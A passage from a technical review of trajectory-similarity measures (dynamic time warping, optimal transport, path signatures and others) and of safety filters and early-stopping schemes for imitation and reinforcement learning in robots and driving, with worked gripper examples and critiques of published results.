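DTW instead matches each position in one sequence with one or more positions in the other. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists the three rules for a valid match: the first positions go together and so do the last, the match never moves backwards in time, and it skips nothing. The DTW distance is the total cost of the cheapest valid match. Let $c(i,j)$ be the distance between position $i$ of the rollout and position $j$ of the demonstration, and let $d(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of matching the first $i$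 positions with the first $j$. Then $d(1,1)=c(1,1)$, and every other cell follows from its neighbours:

$$d(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{\,d(i-1,j),\;d(i,j-1),\;d(i-1,j-1)\,\}$$

Cells outside the table count as infinite. For the delayed gripper, the table looks like this:

| Rollout (down), expert (across) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 |
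| 2 | 3 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | **0** |

For the cell in the third row and third column, the gripper is at 1 and the expert is at 2, so they differ by 1. The neighbouring cells hold 3 (above), 0 (left) and 1 (diagonal). The smallest of these is added to the difference, so the cell gets $1+0=1$. The DTW distance is the value in the bottom right corner, which is 0. The bold cells show the match, in which the expert's first position pairs with both of the rollout's zeros.

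A gripper that starts on time but overshoots at the end (0, 1, 2, 5) scores 2 by either method. Compared index by index, the late gripper is worse (3 against 2), but under DTW the overshooting gripper is worse (2 against 0). The DTW ranking is more useful if there is a wall at 4 centimetres, which only the overshooting gripper would hit, but not if a press comes down on the rail at a fixed time, because then lateness matters. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, count DTW's insensitivity to speed as an advantage, because in robotic tasks the path often matters more than the pace.

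### Stalls and unfinished runs

DTW ignores a pause however long it lasts. If the gripper moves to 1, stays there for 97 steps, and then finishes (0, 1, 1, …, 1, 2, 3), the DTW distance is still 0. At ten steps a second, a car could likewise stop on the motorway for almost ten seconds and then continue along the expert's line without increasing the distance. Adding speed to the state would reveal the stop, but DTW would then also penalise a harmlessly slower drive.

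Unfinished runs have the opposite problem. The rollout 0, 1 contains no mistake, but because its last position must be matched to the expert's last position, its 1 has to match the expert's 1, 2 and 3. This gives a distance of $0+1+2=3$, which is larger than the distance for the overshoot. Any filter that checks runs in progress, such as Correia and Alexandre's DEFENDER, has to deal with this.

One solution is *open-ended* DTW, which *Mining Users' Significant Driving Routes with Low-power Sensors* (2014) uses to compare a car journey in progress with complete earlier journeys. Open-ended DTW takes the smallest value in the last row of the table instead of the corner value. For the rollout 0, 1 the last row is 1, 0, 1, 3, so the distance is 0. Another variant also leaves the beginning open, so the different turns drivers make in car parks don't count. *STRAP* (2024), a method for retrieving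 useful pieces of old robot recordings, uses a similar technique to match a short sequence to any part of a longer one. However, open ends penalize stalling even less. If a gripper never leaves 0, its distance stays at 0, because every step matches the first position of the demonstration.

The other solution is to compare only a recent window of the rollout. *AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024), which trains simulated robots to assemble parts, uses the last ten steps of the robot hand's path. It finds the points on the demonstration nearest to the start and end of the window, then computes DTW between the window and the segment of the demonstration between those points. This detects recent drift quickly, but a robot that sits still on the demonstrated path also gets a distance of zero with this method.

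### A separate test for tempo

*Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning* (Sawada and Tani, 2026) adds a second test to cover this gap. A person guided a humanoid robot's arms through three repeating movements, and a network learned to generate them. Sawada and Tani cut the network's output into cycles and compared each with the average of ten demonstrations. A cycle passed if its DTW distance was at most 0.90 and its duration was within three standard deviations of the demonstrated mean.

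They calibrated the threshold on 30 recorded cycles and 280 deliberately wrong ones, 40 each of seven kinds. At 0.90, the rule accepted every recorded cycle and rejected 85.7% of the wrong ones. Almost all the wrong cycles it accepted were recordings played backwards. This is probably because the movements start and end in the same posture, and a hand that swings out and returns along the same line passes through the same positions in the same order whether played forwards or backwards. By contrast, a one-way path such as the gripper's has a DTW distance of 8 from its reverse.

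The duration test was redundant on these wrong cycles, because the DTW threshold had already rejected every cycle with an implausible length. But those were half cycles and double cycles, which also have the wrong shape. None of the seven kinds was a correct movement at the wrong speed, which is the case the duration test is for. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about that case, and keeping the test, as Sawada and Tani do, is sensible.

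They also tried adding the DTW distance and a duration penalty into a single score. The duration term dominated the sum, and the resulting rule accepted every random walk and every motionless pose. A different weighting might have worked better, but separate limits on distance and duration are easier to get right. However, a limit on total duration does not catch a run that stalls and then rushes to finish on time.

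### Choices that change the result

Two people who both use "DTW distance" can get quite different filters, because the formula leaves a lot open.

**States or actions.** *SAFECAST* (2026), a method for detecting failures in robot policies, compares three-dimensional positions of the robot's hand after subtracting the starting position. For a car, the same subtraction would give a perfect score to a drive parallel to the expert's but in the oncoming lane. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) computes one DTW distance for states and another for actions. One can be large while the other is small. If a policy jerks the steering wheel, the action distance rises at once, but the car's position takes several steps to change. Small corrections to left and right may differ from the expert's at every step but barely change the path.

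**Scaling.** In raw units, driving 1 metre per second too fast counts as much as driving 1 metre off centre. *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rescales every dimension to run from 0 to 1. If speeds range over 10 metres per second and offsets over 60 centimetres, the speed error then counts as 0.1 and an offset of 30 centimetres as 0.5. *ESPADA* (2025), which aligns demonstrations with one another, instead standardises its features so that each has the same spread. Both methods magnify dimensions that vary little in the data, which is desirable for lane position but not for sensor noise.

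DTW adds up the distances between matched points, so longer runs tend to have larger totals. Chen and colleagues divide the total by the length of the longer sequence, while *SAFECAST* and *FineVLA* (2026), a project on training robots to follow detailed instructions, divide it by the number of matched pairs. Either division can hide an error. If the gripper stalls at 1 for 97 steps and then overshoots to 5, it still hits the wall and the total is still 2, but the average per step falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

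Chen and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both compare a rollout with the nearest demonstration, which works better than averaging over all demonstrations when experts behave in different ways. Suppose half the experts pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. A perfect copy of a left-hand drive is 0 metres from half the demonstrations and 2 metres from the others, so its average distance is 1 metre. A drive straight into the obstacle is 1 metre from every demonstration, so it has the same average. Comparing rollouts with the average path would be even worse, because that path goes through the obstacle. The distance to the nearest demonstration separates the two drives, since it is 0 metres for the copy and 1 metre for the crash. Its weakness is that one careless demonstration is enough to make a similarly careless rollout acceptable.

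Abyaneh and colleagues point out that a plain average penalises a policy for reproducing one expert exactly. They use a weighted average instead, with each demonstration's weight inversely proportional to the squared distance between its starting state and the rollout's. This helps if the experts started in different places, but not if they started in the same place and then took different paths. An average path is reasonable when all the experts do the same thing. Sawada and Tani tested held-out demonstrations and found distances of 0.27 to 0.49 from the average of five demonstrations, and 0.50 to 0.73 from a single one.

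All these choices affect the scale, so a threshold from one system can't be carried over to another. *FineVLA* sets one for each dataset, to reject recordings whose actions and movements don't fit together. *SAFECAST* uses 0.02 and rejects rollouts *below* it as near-copies, to keep its training data varied. A natural reference point is the distance between expert demonstrations, since a maximum distance smaller than that would reject experts. In Sawada and Tani's experiment, the hand positions in two human demonstrations of the same movement differed by 23.9 millimetres on average after alignment, compared with 40 millimetres between the demonstrations and the accepted cycles from their main method.

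### Bands and FastDTW

The full table for two 600-step drives has 360,000 cells, and a filter may have to fill in a table for every demonstration. The *Sakoe–Chiba band* limits the work to cells where $i$ and $j$ differ by at most $w$, which leaves about 24,000 cells when $w=20$. The band also limits how long a rollout can stall and still match a demonstration. With $w=1$, the gripper that waits one step still scores 0, but the 100-step stall has no valid match.

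Wu and Keogh (2020) argue in *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates* that the real purpose of a band in dynamic time warping (DTW) is to limit warping, and that the time saved is a side effect. Without a band, DTW can match a single heartbeat to a dozen. On a collection of recorded gestures, classification error was 5.2% with no warping, 3.4% with a band of 4% of the sequence length, and 10.8% with unlimited warping.

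Many researchers use FastDTW to save time. It repeatedly halves the resolution of both sequences, aligns the coarse versions, and refines that alignment within a small radius at each finer resolution. Wu and Keogh found that exact DTW with a band was faster in nearly every realistic case. Aligning two four-minute pieces of music took 46 milliseconds with the exact method and 238 with FastDTW. FastDTW was faster on sequences of more than about 400 points that needed almost unlimited warping, but Wu and Keogh know of no practical application that involves such sequences.

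The approximation can also be very poor. Wu and Keogh constructed two sequences with a true distance of 0.02, for which FastDTW returned 31.24. The coarse versions had aligned in the wrong direction, and the refinement couldn't correct it. They concede that an example built to defeat a method is weak evidence about ordinary data. Stronger evidence comes from another research group, which reran its gesture-recognition experiment at their request. With exact DTW, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.1%, and exact DTW also ran about 24 times faster. FastDTW is still used, for example in *SAFECAST*. It always returns the total distance of some valid match, so its errors are overestimates. An ordinary similarity filter using it would therefore wrongly reject good rollouts rather than accept bad ones.

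### Other measures and what they miss

The table below compares the main alternatives on the gripper example. The step-by-step column covers only the steps that both runs have. The optimal transport column gives an average per step and the other columns give totals, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Rollout | Step by step | Nearest state | DTW | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
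| Late: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Overshoots: 0, 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Stalls at 1 for 97 steps, then finishes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Reversed: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Unfinished: 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |

*Step-by-step distance* is the only one of the four measures that does not penalise a run for being unfinished but does penalise every run that falls behind the demonstration. However, it counts a single early delay again at each later step. Chen and colleagues reject it for this reason, since their robot policies produce runs of varying length.

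*Nearest-neighbour* distance compares each state with the closest demonstrated state, regardless of when the expert visited it. It works on partial runs and needs no alignment, but it ignores the order of states. A car driving the wrong way along the demonstrated route has a distance of 0 if the state doesn't include its heading.

Tang and colleagues compared nearest-state matching with DTW by training policies for 100 assembly tasks in simulation, rewarding the robot for staying close to demonstrated paths. The average success rate was 38.5% without demonstrations, 59.1% with nearest-state matching and 81.5% with DTW. The demonstrations were recordings of the robot pulling the parts apart, played in reverse, so their speeds were physically meaningless and a measure that disregards speed was appropriate. DTW might have a smaller advantage where the demonstrated timing is worth copying.

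*Optimal transport* treats each run as a set of equal weights, one per step, and finds the way of moving the rollout's weights onto the demonstration's that minimises $\sum_{i,j}c(i,j)\,P_{ij}$, where $P_{ij}$ is the weight moved from rollout step $i$ to demonstration step $j$. If the rollout has $M$ steps and the demonstration has $N$, the weights leaving each rollout step must add up to $1/M$ and those arriving at each demonstration step to $1/N$. The measure ignores order, so a reversed run is a perfect match, as Cohen, Luise and colleagues (2021) note in *Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces*. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses DTW instead, to preserve the order of the animals' movements. But optimal transport does account for how long a run spends in each place. The long stall puts 97% of the weight at 1, where the expert spent a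 quarter of the run, and it scores worse than the overshoot. Since DTW and optimal transport miss different things, reporting both is an easy precaution, as *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* does.

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, propose *ordered coverage*, which scores whether the learner has passed through all the demonstrated stages in order. If $q(t,j)$ is near 1 when the learner at step $t$ is close to stage $j$, and near 0 when it is far away, the coverage of the first $j$ stages is

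$$K(t,j)=\max\left(q(t,j)\,K(t,j-1),\;K(t-1,j)\right)$$

Unlike DTW, this measure gives a low score to a run that stalls halfway and never finishes, however long the run. It would have a serious weakness as a filter, though, because the maximum keeps coverage from ever falling. The rollout 0, 1, 9, 2, 3 therefore ends with full coverage despite its excursion to 9, which adds 7 to the DTW distance.

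A *path signature* is a list of integrals computed from a path, and two paths can be compared by comparing their lists. The first level holds the net change in each coordinate. The second holds integrals such as $\int (x-x_0)\,dy$, which depend on the order of movements. If $x$ points forward and $y$ points left, going one metre forward and then one metre left gives 1, while going left first gives 0. Changing the speed or shifting the whole path sideways doesn't change the signature. An excursion straight out and back along the same line adds nothing to it, because the integrals on the way back cancel those on the way out. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, signatures reached 77.5%, slightly below DTW. The measures themselves may not explain that gap, since the signatures covered the whole run so far and DTW covered only the last ten steps.

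*Discriminators* learn the measure from data, so nobody has to decide how to weight an error in metres against one in degrees. Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* that if a discriminator separates expert and learner data too well, the learner gets the same penalty whether it is slightly or hopelessly wrong. This was likely with their demonstrations, because a person had carried a four-legged robot by hand through motions such as a backflip, and at first the learner could do nothing similar. They switched to a Wasserstein loss, which pushes the average scores of expert and learner apart without fixed targets, while penalties keep the score from changing too abruptly. The score then kept falling with distance from the demonstrations. They used DTW afterwards to compare the learned motions with the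 demonstrations.

*Density estimates* measure, often indirectly, how common a state is in the recorded data. Huey and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on features of about 9,000 images of a simulated humanoid. Poor reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar image. Their confidence score is 1 when the reconstruction error is below its average on the training images, and drops to 0.61 at two standard deviations above the average and 0.14 at four. The score helped when the humanoid fell over and another network still classified it as upright. But the training images came from both failed and successful runs, so familiar states were not necessarily good. A filter would need a density estimate trained only on expert data, and even that would not account for the order of the states.

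All the measures so far assume that both runs consist of the same kind of state. A robot arm's joint angles and a video of a human arm have no obvious distance between them. *Gromov DTW*, from Cohen and colleagues, compares distances within one run to distances within the other. With $A_{ij}=1$ where the alignment pairs step $i$ with step $j$, and 0 elsewhere, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(|x_i-x_k|-|y_j-y_l|\right)^2A_{ij}A_{kl}$$

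Gromov DTW compares distances within each run, so if the robot's positions at two moments are far apart, the matching moments in the video should be far apart too. The distance between a run and any shifted, rotated or mirrored copy of it is therefore 0. The gripper's reversed run is the mirror image of the expert's, so its Gromov DTW distance is 0, where ordinary DTW gives 8. Two of Sawada and Tani's three arm movements were mirror images of each other, so Gromov DTW would probably confuse them. The method also needs a lot of computation, because it solves a series of ordinary DTW problems, and preparing each one takes on the order of 400 million operations for two 600-step runs. There is no proof that the series converges.

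## What happens when a learner is stopped for leaving demonstrated behaviour?

A distance measure can filter rollouts only if some action follows when the distance grows too large. The bluntest action is to end the run. DEFENDER, Correia and Alexandre's reinforcement learning method, uses DTW to decide at every step whether to do this, and its results vary widely with the details of the comparison.

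### How DEFENDER decides to stop

DEFENDER blocks the proposed action and ends the run with the task's lowest reward unless the run so far is closer to the safe demonstrations than to the unsafe ones. It compares either states alone or states and actions, including the action just proposed. DEFENDER calculates the DTW distance from the run to each demonstration, reduces the distances for each set to a single number, such as the average, and compares the two numbers.

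If the record holds only states, DEFENDER's decision to stop the learner doesn't depend on the proposed action. The penalty still falls on that action, even though DEFENDER would have blocked any other. This does less harm than it might seem to, because the learning algorithms value an action partly by the state it leads to. Once every action in a state has a low value, the actions leading into that state lose value too.

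The network's prediction of the state after a blocked action may not matter much, because standard implementations of these algorithms ignore the next state when a run ends and learn from the final reward alone. The prediction has an effect only if the implementation treats a stopped run as one that could have continued. The published pseudocode doesn't store a marker for the end of a run, so it's unclear from the pseudocode how stopped runs are treated.

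### A relative test needs examples of failure

DEFENDER has no threshold to tune, because it only checks whether the agent is closer to the safe or the unsafe demonstrations. Suppose the safe demonstrations keep a car at the lane centre and the unsafe ones all end in a ditch two metres to the right. If only the car's current offset counts, a car 0.9 metres to the right may continue and one 1.1 metres to the right must stop, regardless of where driving actually becomes dangerous. A car three metres to the left may also continue, because it is three metres from the safe set and five from the unsafe set, even though no demonstration of either kind went there.

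An absolute test could stop that car. The usual form, as in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), scores how far recent behaviour deviates from successful runs and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two such scores and raises an alarm only when both are too high. These detectors monitor finished policies rather than learners, but they need no examples of failure.

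DEFENDER needs examples of failures, and they have to resemble the failures to come. Correia and Alexandre got theirs by training an agent in a simulator and recording a run after every episode. On a real robot, someone would have to collect the crashes first. Fiorino (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, avoids this by training a sequence model on safe expert runs alone. The model restricts which actions the learner may choose, so the run doesn't have to be stopped. It eliminated unsafe events during training in a small deterministic grid world and reduced them in a partly random simulation of blood-sugar control.

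DEFENDER measures distance with FastDTW, which can overestimate it. With a fixed threshold, the only error an overestimate can cause is stopping a good run. Because DEFENDER uses a relative test, overestimating the distance to the unsafe set can let a bad run continue.

### Mixed results on three tasks

Correia and Alexandre considered eight ways to compare an unfinished run with a finished demonstration. One uses the complete demonstration, and another uses only its last $L$ steps, where $L$ is the length of the run so far. The other six apply a window of 5 or 10 steps to the run, to the demonstration, or to both. Each can be combined with the smallest, largest or average cost over a set, which makes 24 methods. The safe and unsafe sets can use different methods, so there are $24^2=576$ strategies.

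The experiments used three simulated tasks: Hopper (the one-legged robot), an inverted double pendulum (a cart balancing two jointed poles) and Walker2d (a two-legged robot). Agents trained with SAC or TD3, another standard method, for 5,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The experiments used 50 safe and 50 unsafe demonstrations and three random seeds. The table gives the accumulated reward and crash rate for SAC with filters that compare only states.

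| Filter | Hopper | Double pendulum | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,474; 64% | 9,359; 14% | 3,326; 40% |
| Average, 5-step windows on run and demonstrations | 3,557; 9% | 9,357; 21% | 4,178; 8% |
| Average, 10-step windows on run and demonstrations | 3,500; 8% | 9,357; 20% | 4,215; 12% |
| Average, windows of 5 safe and 10 unsafe demonstration steps | 3,600; 11% | 9,357; 22% | 4,281; 13% |
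| Nearest, windows of 5 safe and 10 unsafe demonstration steps | 50; 3% | 9,357; 1% | 4,149; 3% |
| Nearest, windows of 10 demonstration steps | 1; 0% | 9,356; 1% | 3,998; 3% |

The averaging filters cut crashes sharply on Hopper and Walker2d without lowering the reward, but increased them on the pendulum. TD3's crash rate likewise fell from 93% to 14–16% on Hopper and rose from 47% to 55–62% on the pendulum. The strictest filter in the table did very well on two tasks but was useless on Hopper, where it ended runs almost at once.

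The Hopper failure may come from the demonstrations. An agent early in training falls soon after the start, so the end of an unsafe demonstration can look more like the robot's starting position than the end of a safe one does. If the ten-step windows are taken from the ends of the demonstrations, the filter would then classify a run as unsafe immediately. Shortening the safe window to five steps raised the reward from 1 to 50. DTW adds up distances over matched steps, so early in a run the shorter window gives a smaller total and biases the comparison towards "safe". An explicit margin would have the same effect more transparently.

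Correia and Alexandre note the exceptions on the pendulum but don't explain them. A simplified model of a pole that can fall either way suggests a reason. Upright is 0, and half the unsafe demonstrations end at $-1$ (fallen left) and half at $+1$ (fallen right). A pole leaning at 0.8 is 0.8 from the safe set but only 0.2 from the nearest unsafe demonstration, so a nearest-demonstration filter stops it. Its average distance to the unsafe demonstrations is $(0.2+1.8)/2=1$. That average is 1 at every lean between $-1$ and $+1$, so an averaging filter never stops the pole before it has fallen. This fits the 1% crash rate with nearest-demonstration filters, but it doesn't explain why averaging did worse than no filter.

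Filtering takes computing time because it compares every step with 100 demonstrations. The state-only filters made training 19% to 68% longer for SAC and 39% to 142% longer for TD3. Comparing a short window of the run with whole demonstrations took far longer. One such filter, which used states and actions, made TD3 training on Walker2d take 33 times as long and ended runs so early that the agent learned nothing.

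### How much the crash rates prove

Correia and Alexandre chose their filters using the same three tasks on which they report results. They trained a SAC agent on each task, saved its episodes, and worked out where each of 576 strategies would have cut them. A strategy's score was the average fraction of an episode that remained, multiplied by the share of episodes without a crash. The main experiment used the five best strategies for states and the five best for state-action pairs. The results therefore cover only the strategies that scored best on these tasks, and there was no fourth task to test how well they transfer.

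Replaying saved episodes is also an open-loop test, because the filter's decisions don't affect what the agent does next. One of the winning state-action filters stopped both SAC and TD3 agents almost immediately on all three tasks, so it must have performed much better on the recordings. A recorded agent keeps learning after the point where the filter would have stopped it, and later produces runs that pass. A live agent whose early attempts are all stopped almost immediately may never learn enough to produce such runs.

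A run that the filter ends can't count as a crash, so a filter could reach a 0% crash rate by ending every run at the first step. The crash rate therefore means little unless it is checked against the reward. The averaging filters pass this check on Hopper and Walker2d. The crash rate also leaves out any harm caused by ending a run. There is none in a simulator that resets, but a real hopping robot could be damaged on landing if its control were cut in mid-air.

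The paper's results don't support its recommendation to compare states rather than state-action pairs, which rests on the claim that comparing states leads to far fewer crashes. Only two strategies have both a state version and a state-action version, and the crash rates of the two versions differ by at most four percentage points on any task, sometimes in favour of state-action pairs.

Filtering still prevents many crashes on Hopper. If the rates cover all 5,000 episodes, a fall from 64% to 9% means about 450 crashes instead of 3,200. Ten demonstrations of each kind worked nearly as well as 50. The filter that Correia and Alexandre tested with both numbers had crash rates of 16% with ten and 11% with 50. However, unless old recordings are available, any crashes by the agent that supplied the demonstrations should be subtracted from the number prevented.

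### Emergency stops that save practice

Ending runs can also speed up learning. A robot that has to cross one room, for example, needn't learn how to behave in every other room of the building. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) ended runs for this purpose in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*. They collected the states that an expert visits into a *support set*, and ended the run with no further reward when the learner left it. The method needs neither the expert's actions nor any unsafe examples, so a video of the expert could be enough.

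For a task with a limited number of states, let $h(s)$ be the probability that the expert visits state $s$ at least once in a run. Ainsworth and colleagues estimate it by the share of demonstrations that contain $s$. They then remove the rarest states from the support set, as many as they can while the removed probabilities add up to at most an allowance $\xi$. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under these stops loses little compared with the expert:

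$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\xi\,T$$

Here $J$ is a total reward rather than a cost, and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the stops. The bound holds because the expert, run under the same stops, leaves the support set in at most a fraction $\xi$ of its runs and loses at most $T$ each time. $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as the expert under the stops, and removing them can't reduce its reward. With $\xi=0.01$ and the 600-step drive, the loss is at most six steps' reward. If the expert never visits the removed states, there is no loss.

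In return, the learner has fewer states to explore. Some standard bounds on the difficulty of learning contain a term that grows with the square of the number of states, so halving the number of states cuts this term to a quarter.

Estimating $h(s)$ from demonstrations adds an error, and the guarantee for it is very pessimistic. In a world of 64 states, the guarantee requires about 1.5 million demonstrations to ensure with 95% confidence that the estimates add no more than a tenth of the maximum reward to the loss. In practice, ten demonstrations were enough on FrozenLake, a slippery grid on which the agent often moves in a direction it didn't choose. When Ainsworth and colleagues removed half of the grid's states, two standard algorithms learned much faster and ended up only slightly worse, and noisy experts did little damage.

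In continuous tasks, the agent was stopped when any state variable went outside a set minimum or maximum. An agent learning to balance a pendulum normally began by spinning it as fast as possible, and the limits quickly stopped this. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, many agents trained without stops ended up flipping onto their backs and scooting along. Agents trained with stops did consistently better across 48 random seeds, so the stops improved the final policy as well as the speed of learning. However, the comparison doesn't count the training needed to set the limits, which came from the best of several policies that had already learned the task without stops.

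A single support set never ends the run of an agent that stays at the starting point, a weakness it shares with DTW. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest two solutions but tested neither. One is to use a separate set for each time step, which requires more memory and more demonstrations. The other is to end the run when the agent visits a state more often than the expert did, but with only one demonstration, this would also stop the gripper that waits one step before moving.

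Stopping a run punishes the agent only if it would have earned positive reward by continuing. Suppose a robot receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches its goal, 100 steps away. If it provokes a stop on its first step, its total reward is -1 instead of -100, even if that step receives the lowest single-step reward. The robot would therefore learn to trigger the filter. DEFENDER's tasks avoid this problem because they reward the agent for staying upright, but a designer who uses negative step rewards would need a much larger penalty for being stopped.

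Training for humanoid robots now commonly includes stops of this kind, but uses a reference motion instead of a support set. In the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), a run ends if the robot's pelvis moves more than 0.25 metres from its reference position, or if its tilt or the height of its wrists, ankles or pelvis deviates too far. *HuMBLE* (2026) ends runs when the torso strays from the reference and cites sample efficiency as the reason, as Ainsworth and colleagues do. When a robot is recovering from a disturbance, *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) allows 150 bad steps in a row (three seconds) before ending the run, because an immediate stop would leave no time to practise the recovery.

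### Familiar now, unfamiliar later

A run can closely match the demonstrations and still be about to reach states they don't cover. Suppose many recorded cars take a certain motorway exit, but the recordings end soon afterwards. A policy that takes the exit chooses a common action in a common state, but a few seconds later it is on a road for which it has no data.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this by scoring an action by what it makes possible later. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of a state-action pair in the training data. Their score, for a system without randomness, is

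$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;-\log P(s_t,a_t)$$

The maximum is the value at the least familiar moment of the future run, and taking the minimum means assuming that the agent acts to keep that moment as familiar as possible. Suppose taking the exit has density 0.3, but every continuation eventually falls to 0.001 or below. Then $G$ is at least 6.9. Staying on the motorway has density 0.1, and some continuation never falls below 0.05, so $G$ is at most 3.0. A filter that requires a density of at least 0.05 at the current step allows both actions, but one that requires $G\le-\log 0.05\approx 3.0$ allows only staying on the motorway.

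If an action passes this test, some next action will also pass, so the agent can stay near the data indefinitely. Checking the density over a longer plan does not guarantee this. For any planning length, Kang and colleagues construct a data set that leads the planner into a dead end just past its planning horizon, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data.

To learn $G$ from recorded transitions, they repeatedly replace each estimate with

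$$\max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\;\gamma\min_{a'}G(s',a')\right\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This resembles the way reinforcement learning estimates future rewards, with a maximum in place of a sum. The discount $\gamma$ makes the mathematics easier but weakens the guarantee over time. At $\gamma=0.99$, a required density of 0.05 guarantees only about 0.0003 after 100 steps, before any learning error. Without a discount the guarantee doesn't fade like this, but the analysis then needs an extra assumption about how the system settles down.

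How much freedom the filter leaves the agent depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards when uncontrolled. If the data come from random actions, the agent can remain at high density only in a small region near the centre. With data from a noisy controller that keeps correcting the spiral, it can use most of the familiar region. Demonstrations that contain corrections therefore help the filter as well as the policy.

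In experiments by Kang and colleagues, a planner used a learned model of the dynamics to control the hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient's blood sugar. On all three tasks, the Lyapunov density model beat a plain density test, a test based on disagreement between several learned models, and no constraint. Each method used its own best threshold, over five seeds. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its goal with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one, since standing still is familiar behaviour. Kang and colleagues also used the failure rate as a stand-in for leaving the data, which works only because their data contained few failures. If crashes were common in the recordings, the method would treat them as familiar.

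### Stopping when the demonstrations no longer settle the action

The learner needs to know what the expert would do, and distance and density are indirect signs of whether it does. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) test for this more directly in *Learning When to Stop*. In their setting, the learner has demonstrations with actions from a training environment and must act in a test environment where the same actions can have different effects. The learner also has recordings of the expert in the test environment, but these contain only states, like dashcam footage without the steering angles. The paper calls this task *selective imitation* because the learner may stop at any step.

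In the simplest case, all policies are deterministic and the expert belongs to a known list of candidates. The algorithm keeps every candidate that matches all the recorded actions, then selects one as the driver and a few others as *validators*. The run continues only while every validator would choose the same action as the driver. It can therefore continue through an unfamiliar state if they all agree.

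The danger is that the driver departs from the expert before it departs from any validator. Suppose the expert were drawn at random from some distribution over the remaining candidates, and draw $K$ validators from the same distribution. On any recorded test run, each of these $K+1$ policies has a first step at which it would disagree with the driver. Because the policies are interchangeable, the expert is strictly the first to disagree with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1% with 99 validators. A theorem from game theory then gives a way to choose validators that works whichever candidate is the expert. The state-only recordings are necessary because the order of the disagreements depends on which states come up.

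The validators rarely cause the learner to stop in the training environment, because they all agree with the demonstrations from it. Goel and colleagues prove that, with $n$ demonstrations of each kind and $N$ candidates, the probability of stopping there shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. They prove the same rate for the extra cost, compared with the expert, that the learner incurs before it stops in the test environment, measured as a share of the largest possible cost of a run. The horizon affects these bounds only through that largest cost and, for some policy classes, through $N$.

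Plain cloning in an unchanged environment needs far less data than this method. In the earlier example, with a million candidates and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, 1,000 demonstrations were enough to keep the share of faulty runs below 1.8%. The formula for this method gives no useful bound with 1,000 demonstrations. With a million of each kind, it guarantees stops in at most 1.8% of training runs and an extra cost of at most about 8% of the maximum. These are worst-case figures, so the method may do much better in practice. No general limit applies to how often the learner stops in the test environment. If the environment changes drastically, the learner may stop in nearly every run, and that may be the right response.

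Policies that choose actions at random need a different rule, because two of them can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. Goel and colleagues measure the difference between the driver's and each validator's action probabilities at each step as $1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)q(a)}$, and stop when the running total for any validator exceeds a threshold. They have no efficient way to select the validators exactly in this case.

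Their experiment used three heuristically selected validators on a lunar lander. The learner trained on 30 demonstrations without wind, then had to land in a steady wind after a stronger initial push. The experiment also included 30 state-only recordings from the windy version. Over 20 trials, a suitable threshold almost never stopped the learner without wind but often stopped it in the wind. The expert then took over, and the cost fell below that of the unaided learner. The experiment is small and includes no distance-based filter for comparison, so it doesn't show that agreement between validators is a better signal than DTW or density.

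The basic guarantee ignores any cost after a stop, so a car could satisfy it by stopping on a level crossing. The handover in this experiment addresses that gap. Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the cost of the whole run when the expert takes control at the stop, which prevents the learner from handing over too many hopeless situations. This bound requires an expert who is ready to take over. For robots without one, *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) returns the robot to a checkpoint from the demonstrations after a detected failure, so that it can try again from a familiar state.

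## Is it better to discard distant rollouts or to steer them as they are collected?

A crash in a driving simulator does no damage, so engineers don't need to stop a rollout early to prevent one. They can let it finish and discard it if it strayed too far from the log, or they can steer it as it unfolds. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly while developing CAT-K, their steering method for simulated road users.

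### How CAT-K steers a rollout

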